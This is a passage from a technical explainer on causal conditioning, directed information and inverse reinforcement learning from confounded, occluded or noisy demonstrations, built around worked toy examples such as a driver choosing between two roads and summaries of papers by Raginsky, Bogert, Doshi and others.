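A structural model has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent of one another, and no variable is a cause of itself, even indirectly. In the two-road example, one equation picks the road at random, and another computes the place of arrival from the road and a coin toss. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable:

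P(x₁,…,xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ).

The intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the factorized joint distribution, this deletes the factor for X and sets X to x in the remaining factors. The product of those factors is the interventional distribution of the other variables.

Suppose the driver picks each road half the time. If someone forces the driver onto the back road, the factor for the road disappears and the car reaches N half the time. Observing that the driver took the back road leads to the same prediction. But if a tow truck takes the car to N whichever road the driver chose, the factor for the place of arrival disappears and the probability that the driver took the back road is still 1/2. Observing the car at N without this intervention makes that probability 1.

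Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, gives the example of a message sent over a noisy channel. The statistical dependence between the sent and decoded messages is symmetric, but changing the sent message affects the decoded one and not the other way around. Raginsky proves more generally that an intervention affects only variables downstream of it, and that setting all the direct causes of a variable gives it the same distribution as observing them at those values.

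### Causal conditioning as an intervention

Tsur and colleagues apply this to two sequences by interleaving them in order of time, X₁, Y₁, …, Xₙ, Yₙ, and letting each variable depend on everything before it. The joint probability is then

∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x^{i-1}, y^{i-1}) × ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x^i, y^{i-1}).

Setting the whole X sequence deletes the first product. The second product is P(y^n||x^n) by definition, so

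P(y^n | do(X^n = x^n)) = P(y^n||x^n).

Raginsky had already proved this for any division of an ordered list of variables into those someone sets and those left alone. Tatikonda and Mitter had arrived at the same construction independently of Pearl.

When states and actions alternate in the order S₁, A₁, S₂, A₂, deleting the dynamics from the joint distribution leaves P(A^T||S^T), which describes how the agent would act if something outside its control fixed the states. Deleting the policy instead leaves P(S^T||A^{T-1}), which describes how the states would evolve if someone else fixed the actions.

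The proof assumes that the list contains every common cause of its variables. If the list omits one, the disturbances in the equations are no longer independent, and the factors that remain after the deletion may be wrong.

### The gap between observing and setting

The divergence between two distributions is the expected log of the ratio of their probabilities, and it is zero only if they are the same. We can use it to measure how much difference it makes whether someone sets X^n or only observes it. The joint probability equals both P(x^n) P(y^n|x^n) and P(x^n||y^{n-1}) P(y^n||x^n). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

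log [P(y^n|x^n) / P(y^n||x^n)] = log [P(x^n||y^{n-1}) / P(x^n)].

The expected value of the left-hand side is the average divergence between observing X^n and setting it. That of the right-hand side is H(X^n) − H(X^n||Y^{n-1}), which equals the directed information I(Y^{n-1}→X^n) carried by the feedback. Without hidden common causes, observing and setting X^n therefore differ only to the extent that earlier values of Y influence later values of X.

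For the two-road driver, the gap between observing the place of arrival and setting it is 0.311 bits, the information that the choice of road gives about the arrival. For the driver who calls home from N, observing the actions also differs from setting them. On the back road, a call means the car is at N and silence means it is at M, but forcing the driver to call or stay silent leaves the two places equally likely. The ratio of the place's probability given the observed action to its probability given the forced one is therefore 2 on the half of trips that use the back road and 1 on the rest, so the average gap is 0.5 bits, which is the directed information from states to actions.

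Raginsky concludes that when the gap is small, passive observation can replace an experiment. When the gap equals the entire mutual information, the conservation law implies that X has no effect on Y. This happens in the coin-tossing channel when the sender copies earlier outputs.

### The back-door criterion

The driver in the earlier example hears on the radio whether the back road will lead to M or N, and takes it on half of the M days and 90 per cent of the N days. This driver uses the back road on 70 per cent of all days and reaches N by it on 45 per cent, so 64 per cent of back-road trips end at N. If a dispatcher ordered the driver onto the back road every day, only half of the trips would end at N.

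Pearl's back-door criterion identifies variables that can correct such a discrepancy. Let S be the variables someone might set, T the outcome, and Z a group of recorded variables that S does not affect. If Z blocks every path in the causal graph that connects S to T through an arrow into S, then

P(t | do(s)) = Σ P(t | s,z) P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. In the example, Z is the announcement. The back road always leads to N on half of the days and never on the other half, so the formula gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

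Raginsky replaces the condition about paths with I(T→S|Z) = 0, where this conditional directed information is the average divergence between observing S and setting it, once Z is known. The proof starts from

P(t | do(s)) = Σ P(t | do(s),z) P(z | do(s)).

Because S does not affect Z, the last factor is simply P(z). Because the divergence is zero, P(t|do(s),z) equals P(t|s,z), and the formula follows.

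This version measures how much confounding a set of variables leaves uncorrected. For the driver with the radio, the gap between observing and setting the road is 0.042 bits without the announcement and zero with it. Raginsky compares this to a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that loses nothing relevant. Calculating the gap requires the interventional distribution, which is usually what the observer wants to find, whereas Pearl's version requires only the graph.

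The formula can hold even when the conditional directed information is not zero, although Raginsky also states that a value of zero is necessary. Suppose Z and U are independent fair coins, S records whether they match, and T copies U. Observing S and Z reveals T, while setting S leaves T a fair coin, so the conditional directed information is 1 bit. The errors cancel when we average over Z, and the formula correctly gives T even odds. Tsur and colleagues state only that a value of zero is sufficient.

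### Hidden common causes

Tsur and colleagues illustrate confounding with two variables, X and Y, that both copy a third variable, Z. For example, suppose a car's battery is faulty half the time, and a warning light comes on exactly when it is. A mechanic never looks at the light but can hear the fault in the sound of the engine, and always replaces a faulty battery. The records contain the light (X) and the repair (Y) but not the fault (Z).

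In the records, the mechanic replaces the battery every time the light is on, so the causally conditioned probability of this repair is 1. Multiplying this probability by the probability of the light gives the correct joint distribution. But if someone rigs the light to stay on, the mechanic replaces the battery only half the time. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that observing X and setting X give different results in this example for any probability of Z strictly between 0 and 1.

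Directed information calculated from these records is misleading too. It is 1 bit from the light to the repair, although the light has no influence on the repair, and the feedback from the repair to the light is zero. The formula for the gap therefore implies that observing the light and setting it are equivalent, but the true gap is 1 bit. If we add the fault to the start of the sequence, deleting the factor for the light leaves P(z) P(y|z), which correctly predicts what happens when someone rigs the light.

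A mechanic who relied on the light would produce exactly the same records as one who listened to the engine. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states more generally that two causal models can generate the same distribution, so predicting an intervention takes more information than the distribution contains. A causal graph can sometimes supply that information, and Raginsky's definition of directed information uses the graph. It gives a gap of 1 bit between observing and setting the light for the mechanic who listens to the engine, and a gap of zero for the mechanic who reads the light.

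This partly answers Shalizi's complaint that directed information ignores common causes. In *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, Shalizi writes that Raginsky's paper made him less confident in that opinion, and he suggests working out how much of causal inference can be expressed in terms of information theory.

### What the dynamics must describe

The maximum causal entropy recursion averages over the states that would follow each action the agent might take, so the dynamics it is given must be P(S^T | do(A^{T-1})). A physical model of a helicopter can supply this distribution, but dynamics estimated from records of behaviour may not.

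If the records omit the radio announcement, the back road appears to lead to N 64 per cent of the time. An observer who uses this figure to explain why the driver takes the back road on 70 per cent of days infers that N is worth 0.847/0.643 = 1.32 more than M. Using the correct figure of 50 per cent raises the estimate to 1.69, which is still below the true 2.20 because it doesn't account for what the driver heard.

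A hidden variable does not always cause this problem. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, consider a robot that pushes blocks of unknown mass and friction. Let h be everything recorded before the action a, and let p be the hidden physical properties. The records give

P(s′|h,a) = Σ P(s′|h,p,a) P(p|h,a).

If the robot chose its action using only h and independent noise, the choice provides no evidence about p beyond h, so P(p|h,a) = P(p|h). The right-hand side then equals P(s′|h,do(a)). Hidden properties make the outcome uncertain, but they confound the records only if they also influence the action by an unrecorded route. The two-door agent has no such route because it can learn about the prize only from its recorded sensor readings.

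The argument requires the complete history. Suppose the back road leads to the same place on Monday and Tuesday, either M or N with equal probability. The driver takes it on Monday and repeats the trip on Tuesday only if it led to N. An observer who looks at Tuesday alone would conclude that the back road always leads to N, but a driver sent down it on Tuesday regardless of Monday's result would reach N half the time.

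Including Monday's arrival removes the confounding. But the driver never takes the back road on Tuesday after arriving at M on Monday, so the records contain no evidence about where it would lead in that case. Yang and colleagues therefore also require that every action of interest have a positive probability in each history.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, study hidden variables within the maximum causal entropy framework. They give the example of medical records that list treatments and outcomes but omit the symptoms that guided the doctor. If z is the hidden context, such records determine

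P(s′|s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a,z) P(z|s,a).

In the interventional dynamics, P(z|s) would replace P(z|s,a). For the driver with the radio, the back road leads to N with probability 0.64 given that the driver took it, but with probability 0.5 overall.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the expected reward using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden context. But they keep a transition model averaged over the expert's behaviour, so the probability of N in the driver example would still be 64 per cent. Their method therefore addresses one part of the confounding but does not supply the interventional dynamics that the original principle requires.

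The right dynamics can also depend on what someone wants to predict. *CAR-DESPOT* (2023), a planning method for robots, uses P(s′|s,a) for an agent that reacts reflexively to hidden influences and P(s′|s,do(a)) for one that chooses deliberately. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a model of only part of an agent's observations may fail when the policy changes, which makes it unsuitable for planning. Recording a variable that blocks the confounding can fix this, as the announcement does for the driver.

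### What the policy factors describe

The factors of P(A^T||S^T) describe how an agent responds to states only if the recorded states are the ones it responds to. For the mechanic who listens to the engine, the factor for the repair assigns probability 1 to replacing the battery when the light is on. Someone who interpreted this as a response to the light would wrongly predict that rigging the light would change the repair.

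This doesn't matter for forecasting while conditions stay the same, because the light predicts the repair perfectly. The chain rule holds for every joint distribution, so an observer can forecast with causally conditioned probabilities whether or not they describe interventions. The observer can go wrong when inferring a reward or predicting behaviour after a change, because a mechanic who responds to the light and one who responds to the engine would behave identically until someone tampered with the light.

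Earlier actions can mislead in the same way. If an expert knew something missing from the records, the expert's actions are evidence about it, but a learner's own actions are not. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) distinguishes the policy given the expert's earlier actions from the policy when someone else has set those actions. It notes that the second policy cannot be identified without further assumptions when the expert's knowledge is hidden. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* shows by example that standard inverse reinforcement learning may fail to match the expert's performance under such confounding.

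### Other meanings of "causal entropy"

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, use the name "causal entropy" for the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, after someone sets X:

H_c(Y | do(X∼X′)) = Σ P(X′=x) H(Y | do(X=x)).

The analyst chooses the distribution of X′, which determines how often X takes each value. If a coin toss sets the driver's road, the causal entropy of the arrival in this sense is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Someone who did not know which road the coin chose would have 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the arrival.

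Unlike H(A^T||S^T), this quantity can exceed the plain entropy. If the driver normally takes the main road nine times in ten, the place of arrival has an entropy of 0.286 bits, but forcing the driver to take the back road every time raises it to 1 bit. Simoes and colleagues average over what would happen after the intervention, whereas H(A^T||S^T) averages over trajectories as they actually occur.

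To measure how much control one variable gives over another, Simoes and colleagues subtract their causal entropy from H(Y) and call the result causal information gain. Control need not weaken along a chain of causes. For example, a driver may be unable to choose between two car parks in a town but still be able to choose the town.

Their causal entropy has a chain rule, but not every measure based on interventions does. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that an earlier measure, causal information flow, generally lacks one because it uses interventional conditioning. The paper proposes an alternative that has a chain rule and uses only ordinary conditioning, adjusted to the system's mechanisms.

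*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) discusses a principle with a similar name, Causal MaxEnt, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2006. Causal MaxEnt first maximises the entropy of a cause, subject to what is known about it, and then maximises the entropy of the effect given the cause. Janzing derives the principle from the assumption that separate mechanisms constrain the cause and its link to the effect.

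In Janzing's example, a ball enters a device through one of three openings. The first opening leads to two possible exits, and the other two both lead to a single third exit. Maximising joint entropy gives each of the four possible paths a probability of 1/4, so the ball enters the first opening half the time because that opening leads to two exits. Causal MaxEnt gives each opening a probability of 1/3.

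For the original two-road driver, Causal MaxEnt and maximum causal entropy both give each road a probability of 0.5. They disagree if the driver can also choose between two deliveries at N. Causal MaxEnt sets the road probabilities first, so they stay at 0.5, while maximum causal entropy gives the back road a probability of 0.586. Preferring to have more options later is reasonable for an agent who looks ahead, but not for a physical object such as a ball.

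Janzing also criticises Ziebart and colleagues' justification for their principle. He argues that not yet knowing a later observation is no reason to ignore what one already knows about its effects. This is a good objection to maximising the entropy of one action at a time, which is how Janzing describes their principle. But Ziebart and colleagues maximise the sum of the entropies over all the actions, so later choices affect earlier ones, as the figure of 0.586 shows.

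Maximising entropy one step at a time can also make the constraints impossible to satisfy. Janzing considers two causally unconnected variables, each equal to 1 or −1, whose product must average 1. Causal MaxEnt makes both values of the first variable equally likely, and then no independent distribution for the second satisfies the constraint.

Granger causality, which concerns only prediction, also depends on which variables are recorded, as Tsur and colleagues point out. A warning light that comes on before each repair Granger-causes the repairs if the record omits the battery fault that causes both, but not if the fault is included.

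## Demonstrations that the observer sees only in part

A demonstrator may know its situation fully while the observer's record has gaps or errors. A camera can lose sight of a pedestrian behind a tree or place the pedestrian on the wrong side of the street. Suppose the only record of the two-road driver is a list of arrivals, 65 per cent at M and 35 per cent at N. The observer has to work out how often the driver took the back road before inferring how much the driver values N.

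### Looking back over the whole record

The model must still describe a driver who chooses a road without knowing where it will lead. The observer, however, studies the trip after it is over and can use the place of arrival as evidence about which road the driver took. The observer therefore infers the hidden actions with ordinary conditional probabilities, which can depend on later events, but models the driver's choices with causally conditioned probabilities, which depend only on events up to each choice.

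In a longer record, the observer can infer a hidden step by combining two numbers for each value the step might have had. The forward message is the joint probability of that value and everything recorded up to that time. The backward message is the probability of everything recorded afterwards, given that value. Multiplying the two and normalising over the possible values gives the probability of each value given the whole record.

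For example, suppose the driver takes the back road 70 per cent of the time and the car arrives at M. The forward messages are 0.3 for the main road and 0.7 for the back road. The backward messages are 1 and 1/2, the probabilities of reaching M by each road. The products are 0.3 and 0.35, so the probability that the driver took the back road is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.

Because the messages pass from one step to the next, the observer does not have to list every way of completing the record. With 11 states and four actions, a gap of five steps has about 165 million conceivable completions.

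*Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses these messages to model agents whose decisions depend on several hidden factors. In the motivating example, a self-driving car can see where a pedestrian is but not which bus stop or side of the road the pedestrian prefers. The pedestrian's policy depends on current position and preferences, while the car infers the preferences from the whole walk. The method learns a policy directly rather than inferring a reward, so it need not assume that the pedestrian is rational. In three simulated tasks, it could do about as well with hidden-factor labels for only some of the recorded runs as with labels for all of them.

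### Feature totals that depend on a guess

Inferring a reward from an incomplete record is harder because the demonstrated feature totals are no longer fixed numbers. Let y be the visible part of a demonstration and z the hidden part. The principle of latent maximum entropy, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2001 for models of language, replaces the demonstrated totals with

Ẽ[φ] = Σ P̃(y) Σ P(z|y) φ(y,z),

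where P̃(y) is the share of demonstrations with visible part y, and the inner sum runs over the ways of completing it. But P(z|y) depends on the demonstrator's policy, which is what the observer is trying to find. The unknown policy therefore appears on both sides of the feature-matching constraint.

In the two-road example, let the feature be the number of back-road trips. Its weight is v/2, where v is the value of N relative to M. If the driver takes the back road with probability b, a car at M came that way with probability b/(2 − b), and a car at N certainly did. The constraint is

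b = 0.35 + 0.65 × b/(2 − b).

The equation has two solutions, b = 0.7 and b = 1. Their average, 0.85, is not a solution, because the right-hand side is 0.83 at that value. The permitted policies therefore do not form a convex set, and a search may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

In the solution b = 1, the driver always takes the back road, and every arrival at M is the result of an unlucky trip. This solution satisfies the constraint, even though it predicts that half of all trips end at N, compared with 35 per cent in the record. Maximising the entropy rules it out because the driver's choice of road has zero entropy.

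*Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data* (2021) shows that if each observation identifies a single outcome, the guess is no longer needed and the problem reduces to ordinary maximum entropy. This would happen if the back road always led to N.

### Expectation-maximisation

The usual remedy is expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models to incomplete data. It alternates between two steps:

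- The E-step uses the current reward weights to compute P(z|y), and from it the expected feature totals.
- The M-step holds these totals fixed and refits the weights, as if the record were complete.

With the totals fixed, the M-step is the familiar feature-matching problem. The algorithm stops when the weights no longer change.

Suppose the observer first assumes that the driver uses each road half the time. Under that assumption, a car at M came by the back road with probability 1/3. The observer counts a third of the arrivals at M and all the arrivals at N as back-road trips, so the estimated share of back-road trips is 0.65/3 + 0.35 = 0.567. Refitting the reward to this share gives v = 0.54. Under the new policy, a car at M is more likely to have come by the back road, so the next estimate is higher.

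| Round | Estimated share of back-road trips | Inferred value of N relative to M |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.691 | 1.61 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 1.69 |

The limit is the value an observer would have inferred from seeing the roads. In this small example, the observer could compute it directly by doubling the share of arrivals at N, but such a direct calculation is rarely possible in longer tasks.

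Arrivals carry only 23 per cent as much statistical information about b as the roads themselves, so an observer who sees only arrivals needs just over four times as many trips to estimate b with the same precision. EM also converges slowly when much of the information is missing. Here, each round near the solution removes only 23 per cent of the remaining error.

Simpler ways of filling in the roads fail here. If the observer used only what came before each choice, the estimate would stay at 0.5. If the observer assigned each arrival to its most likely road, starting from even odds, every car at M would count as a main-road trip. The estimated share would be 0.35 and the inferred value of N would be −1.24, which has the wrong sign. Starting from the correct share of 0.7 would also fail, because the back road would then be more likely for every arrival and the estimate would jump to 1.

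Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) applied EM to reward inference in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*. They started from the 2008 version of maximum entropy, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. With hidden data, the exact solution no longer has the simple exponential form, because changing a trajectory's probability also changes the guess about what was hidden. Following Wang and colleagues, they dropped the extra terms and kept the exponential form as an approximation. Since EM may stop at a local optimum, they ran it from several random starting weights and kept the result with the highest entropy.

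### Robots that lose sight of their teachers

Much of this work began with robots that watch other robots. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a learner that cannot see some stretches of the route patrolled by two robots. It infers the robots' rewards, computes their policies and predicts where they will be.

Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi first handled the hidden parts of demonstrations by leaving them out. According to *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they compared the feature totals of the model and the demonstrations only over states the learner could see. This avoids guessing, but it can discard the most important evidence. Suppose trees hide the whole back road from a camera. A feature that occurs only on that road adds nothing to either total, so its gradient is zero and its weight never changes. Bogert, Lin and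 colleagues therefore turned to EM.

In the first of two tests, a simulated drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors, some of them forested. The fugitive wants to reach a safe sector and avoid a dangerous one, and each move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten. The drone cannot see the fugitive in the forest, but where the fugitive emerges is evidence about the route.

In the second, people sorted 24 balls into two bins while a motion-capture system and a video camera recorded them. Some of the balls were soft clay, a stand-in for ripe fruit, and needed a gentle grip. Neither system could measure grip force, but a gentle grip usually takes longer, and the model's state includes the duration of the previous action. The learner could therefore infer how someone had gripped a ball from the state that followed. A robot arm learned from these recordings to sort the balls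 and handle the soft ones gently.

Two other papers deal with complications of having several robots. Bogert and Doshi (2015), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation*, no longer assume that the learner knows how often the other robots' movements go wrong. Bogert and Doshi (2017), in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, consider robots that work close together and block each other from view. The E-step takes a lot of computation when gaps are long, so they estimate it by randomly sampling the hidden values in blocks.

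### Unreliable sensors

A record can also be complete but wrong. Suppose a camera at the junction names the driver's road correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the driver takes the back road on 70 per cent of trips, the camera reports it on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent. An observer who trusts the camera infers that v is 0.98 instead of 1.69, because the camera's errors make the driver seem more indifferent between the roads. Recording more trips does not remove this error. An observer who knows the camera's accuracy can recover the true share of back-road trips, (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7.

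Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, were early to include such errors in reward inference. They wanted to predict where people would walk from video, using the output of an imperfect tracking program. The model assumes that the pedestrian knows where they are and that only the observer is uncertain. The probability of a path s and a series of tracker readings u is proportional to

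exp Σₜ [w·φ(sₜ) + c log P(uₜ|sₜ)].

With c = 1, the readings have the same weight as under Bayes' rule. Kitani and his co-authors fit c during training, so that readings from a poor tracker can count for less. With c = ½, for example, a reading that favours one position by four to one counts as only two to one.

They used 92 videos from two scenes, in which people approached a car, left a car or walked through. The 40 features included nearness to pavements, grass, buildings and cars. The model forecast the paths in the test videos better than a model that considered only the next step and a model based on how often people had previously moved in each direction. It learned, for instance, that people prefer the pavement to a shorter diagonal across a car park. But the forecasting test did not use the tracker's readings, so it supports the inferred rewards and not the treatment of noise.

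Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022) object in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* that this method does not use the learned policy to improve its estimate of where the person was. In the two-road example, stopping after the first round of EM would have a similar effect and leave v at 0.54.

Their own method treats gaps and noise together. If x is the true trajectory and ω is what the sensors reported, the E-step uses

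P(x|ω) = P(ω|x) P(x) / P(ω),

where P(ω|x) describes the sensors and P(x) comes from the current policy. The M-step then fits the maximum causal entropy policy. With unlimited data, the true policy satisfies the feature constraint, because averaging P(x|ω) over the observations gives back P(x). Assigning each observation to its most likely cause does not have this property.

The method was tested on a simulated fugitive who carries a hidden tracking device and moves between 11 places, heading for one of two possible safe houses. At each step, a radio tower receives one of 12 signals, either an estimate of the fugitive's position or nothing. The estimates get less accurate with distance. A mountain range blocks many transmissions from behind it, so receiving no estimate is also evidence about where the fugitive is.

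The alternatives included replacing each signal with the most likely position, discarding the silences, and using the earlier EM method to fill in the silences while trusting all the signals received. All three stopped improving at a relatively high error, even with low noise. Only the new method learned accurately at both noise levels, over 800 trials with low noise and 160 with high noise. It used the correct model of the tower's errors, which an observer in the field would have to estimate.

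### Confounding elements

Sensors may also respond to things other than the demonstrator. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) gives each observation a label for its source, which may be the demonstrator or one of a known list of "confounding elements", such as a passer-by. The labels are usually uncertain. The algorithm samples labels, states and actions in turn, updates its model of the sensors, and passes the resulting probabilities to the E-step.

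In one test, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares 20 times. Each step produced 40 observations, divided equally among the agent and each of the confounding elements. With 13 of these elements, only about three observations in 40 came from the agent. The method still did nearly as well as one that saw the true trajectories, provided it had reasonable initial guesses about the sources. With no such guesses but a correct model of every source, it did well with up to six. Treating every observation as the agent's worked perfectly when there were no other sources, but the error rose quickly as their number grew.

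The second test simulated a robot arm that inspects onions and separates the blemished ones. The learner observed the robot through one camera while a person in a shirt the colour of the robot's gripper walked behind it, someone else blocked the view, and other onions lay nearby. A mirror behind the robot gave a second view. The learner had no prior instructions for interpreting the reflections and inferred how to do so by updating its sensor model during learning. With reasonable guesses about the sources, its error was very low after four demonstrations. Of the other methods, only one improved with more demonstrations. It was given the true trajectories and needed only two demonstrations, one for each kind of onion.

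In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) propose an alternative to EM. They sum the probabilities of the possible completions and adjust the reward weights directly to make the visible record more likely, with a prior that favours some weights over others. To shorten the sum, they search forwards from the start of each gap and backwards from its end, and keep only the possibilities that both searches reach. They also mention a method by Mai and co-authors that fills gaps by solving linear equations, but it requires a process that never returns to an earlier state.

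The experiment used 12 recorded demonstrations by a person sorting onions, with an average of four hidden states in each and errors in about 30 per cent of the observations. A real robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with the policy from each method. With the new method, 92 per cent of the onions the arm put in the bin were blemished, and it binned 77 per cent of all the blemished onions. With EM, the figures were 62 and 64 per cent. The new method also learned more than ten times as fast as EM.

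The physical test was small, and one batch had 30 blemished onions while the other had 25. The new method also had a prior that EM lacked, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from replacing EM.

### When hidden steps cannot be recovered

Neither method can recover a difference that does not affect the record. If the junction camera were right only half the time, it would report each road equally often whatever the driver did. At 55 per cent accuracy, recovery is possible in principle, but correcting for the camera's errors multiplies the sampling error by ten. After 100 trips, the standard error in the estimated share of back-road trips would be about 0.5, which makes the estimate useless.

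Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, give a general test for whether observations alone can determine the probabilities of hidden outcomes. The probabilities of the observations are linear in the hidden probabilities, so the observer can write the relation as a matrix. If some change to the hidden probabilities leaves the probability of each observation the same, the observations alone cannot determine the hidden probabilities. Such a change always exists when there are fewer kinds of observation than hidden outcomes.

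Suppose the driver has a third road, which leads to N a quarter of the time. If the driver reaches N on 35 per cent of trips, they could be taking the back road 70 per cent of the time and the main road otherwise, or the back road 40 per cent of the time and the third road otherwise. Any mixture of these two policies also fits.

An assumption about the reward can settle the question. If the driver cares only about reaching N, the model has one unknown, v, and the record fixes it at 2.56. The driver then takes the main road 15 per cent of the time, the third road 29 per cent and the back road 55 per cent. If each road may also have its own unknown cost, many rewards fit the record. Bogert and Kothe's principle then selects the policy with the highest entropy, which here is the same policy. This choice in effect attributes the driver's behaviour to the destination, although the record contains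 no evidence against road costs.

This version of the principle requires the model to reproduce the distribution of observations, which excludes the false solution in which the original two-road driver always takes the back road. Bogert and Kothe state that the resulting problem is convex, but their proof assumes that a mixture of two exponential-form distributions also has that form, which is not true in general. Suppose one driver takes the back road with probability 0.9 each day and another with probability 0.1, and each driver's daily choices are independent. In an equal mixture of the two, Monday's choice helps to predict Tuesday's, which is impossible in an exponential model based only on the number of back-road trips. In their appendix, they describe the form they solve as non-convex, and they run the solver from ten random starting points.

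They tested the method on random problems with ten hidden outcomes. When the observations were noisy or incomplete, about 57 per cent of runs recovered the hidden distribution almost exactly, even though the observations alone often could not determine it. The other 43 per cent had larger errors and included most runs with fewer than six kinds of observation. Adding a second sensor greatly reduced the errors. These results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, the method needed between about 4,000 and more than 16 million observations to outperform a simpler one that first estimates the hidden distribution and then fits the features.

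Recovery also depends on knowing the dynamics. If the observer does not know the probability p that the back road leads to N, the arrivals determine only the product b × p = 0.35. If the driver takes the back road 70 per cent of the time (b = 0.7) and p = 0.5, then v = 1.69 and the driver prefers N. If b = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the driver is indifferent between N and M. If b = 0.35 and p = 1, then v = −0.62 and the driver prefers M. No number of arrivals can distinguish these cases, but an observer who watched the junction for a few weeks could estimate b directly.

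## Demonstrators who act on information the learner lacks

A demonstrator may know more than the learner will know when it has to act, even if the record of the demonstrations is complete and accurate. For example, local drivers know which roads flood, and engineers often train robots to copy an expert program that has access to the full state of the simulation. Learning from such demonstrations means inferring the demonstrator's reward and then acting well on that reward with less information. A learner that copies the demonstrator's behaviour will act badly even if the reward has been inferred perfectly.

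### A demonstrator who sees the prize

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-door example can see the prize. The rewards are still 1 for the right door and −1 for the wrong one, so the demonstrator chooses the right door with odds of exp(2) to 1, or 88 per cent of the time. The record contains the prize's location and the sensor's reading on each trial, although the demonstrator ignored the sensor. An observer who knows that the demonstrator saw the prize correctly infers a reward of ½ log(0.88/0.12) = 1.

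The learner has only one sensor reading, which is right 85 per cent of the time. Its best policy is always to follow the sensor. If it instead copies how often the demonstrator's choice agreed with the sensor, it follows the reading with probability

0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77,

and finds the prize only 69 per cent of the time. The copy treats the sensor's errors as if they were the demonstrator's choices.

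### Features that no policy can match

The observer might instead look for a policy that uses only the sensor and matches the demonstrator's success rate. No such policy exists, because 88 per cent is more than the sensor allows. Let the feature be 1 for the right door and −1 for the wrong one. The demonstrator's average is 0.76, and the learner's cannot exceed 0.7. If r is the weight on this feature, the dual function is

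g(r) = log[exp(0.7r) + exp(−0.7r)] − 0.76r.

For large r this is close to 0.7r − 0.76r = −0.06r, so it has no minimum. The gap between the demonstrated and predicted averages never falls below 0.06, and every update raises the weight further.

The resulting policy gets closer and closer to always following the sensor, which is the best the learner can do. But the reward becomes distorted. By the time r reaches 20, a learner that plans with this reward would give up as much as 6 in reward for a perfect reading whose true value is 0.3.

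Allowing a margin in the match keeps the weight finite but does not make it correct. If the learner's success rate may fall short of the demonstrator's by 5 percentage points, the fitted reward is 2.55, and with a margin of 10 points it is 1.58. Recovering the true value of 1 requires a margin of 17 points, the difference between the demonstrator's 88 per cent and the 71 per cent that a randomising agent with the same reward achieves with the sensor. The observer cannot calculate this margin without knowing the reward.

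The same error can occur without any warning. A demonstrator with a reward of 0.8 finds the prize 83 per cent of the time. A learner with the sensor can match this rate, but only by following the sensor 97 per cent of the time, so the fitted reward is 2.60. With three readings, the learner can also match the original 88 per cent, and the fitted reward is then about 1.5. In both cases the algorithm converges normally, but the fitted reward represents the demonstrator's better information as a stronger desire for the prize.

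### Separate information for demonstrator and learner

The remedy is to infer the reward with each action conditioned on what the demonstrator had seen, then have the learner plan with that reward and its own observations. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* notes that the learner's best policy may differ from the demonstrator's even when the learner knows the reward.

Planning can also produce useful behaviour that the demonstrations never contain. Suppose the learner can take as many sensor readings as it likes, and each one reduces its reward by 0.05. Its best plan is to take readings until one door has two more in its favour than the other. This takes 2.7 readings on average, finds the prize 97 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.81 after the deductions. The demonstrator earns 0.76 because it makes random mistakes. A learner that copied the demonstrator would never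 take a reading, since the demonstrator never did, and would choose a door at random.

This approach requires the observer to find out or model what the demonstrator knew. If the record lists only which door the demonstrator chose, the choices split evenly between left and right, and every value of r fits. Opening the doors after each trial would solve the problem, because the observer doesn't need to know where the prize was until after the demonstrator has chosen.

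An observer with a good model can sometimes do without the missing information. Suppose the observer has no record of the announcements the driver with the radio hears, but knows that they are always right and that the back road leads to N on half of all days. The driver reaches N on 45 per cent of all days, and so must take the back road on 0.45/0.5 = 90 per cent of the days when it leads there. From this the observer can recover the correct value of v, 2.20.

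The demonstrator's beliefs may also be wrong, which Jarrett and colleagues allow for. Even then, the learner should plan with the true dynamics and sensor probabilities.

### Taking knowledge for a dislike of maps

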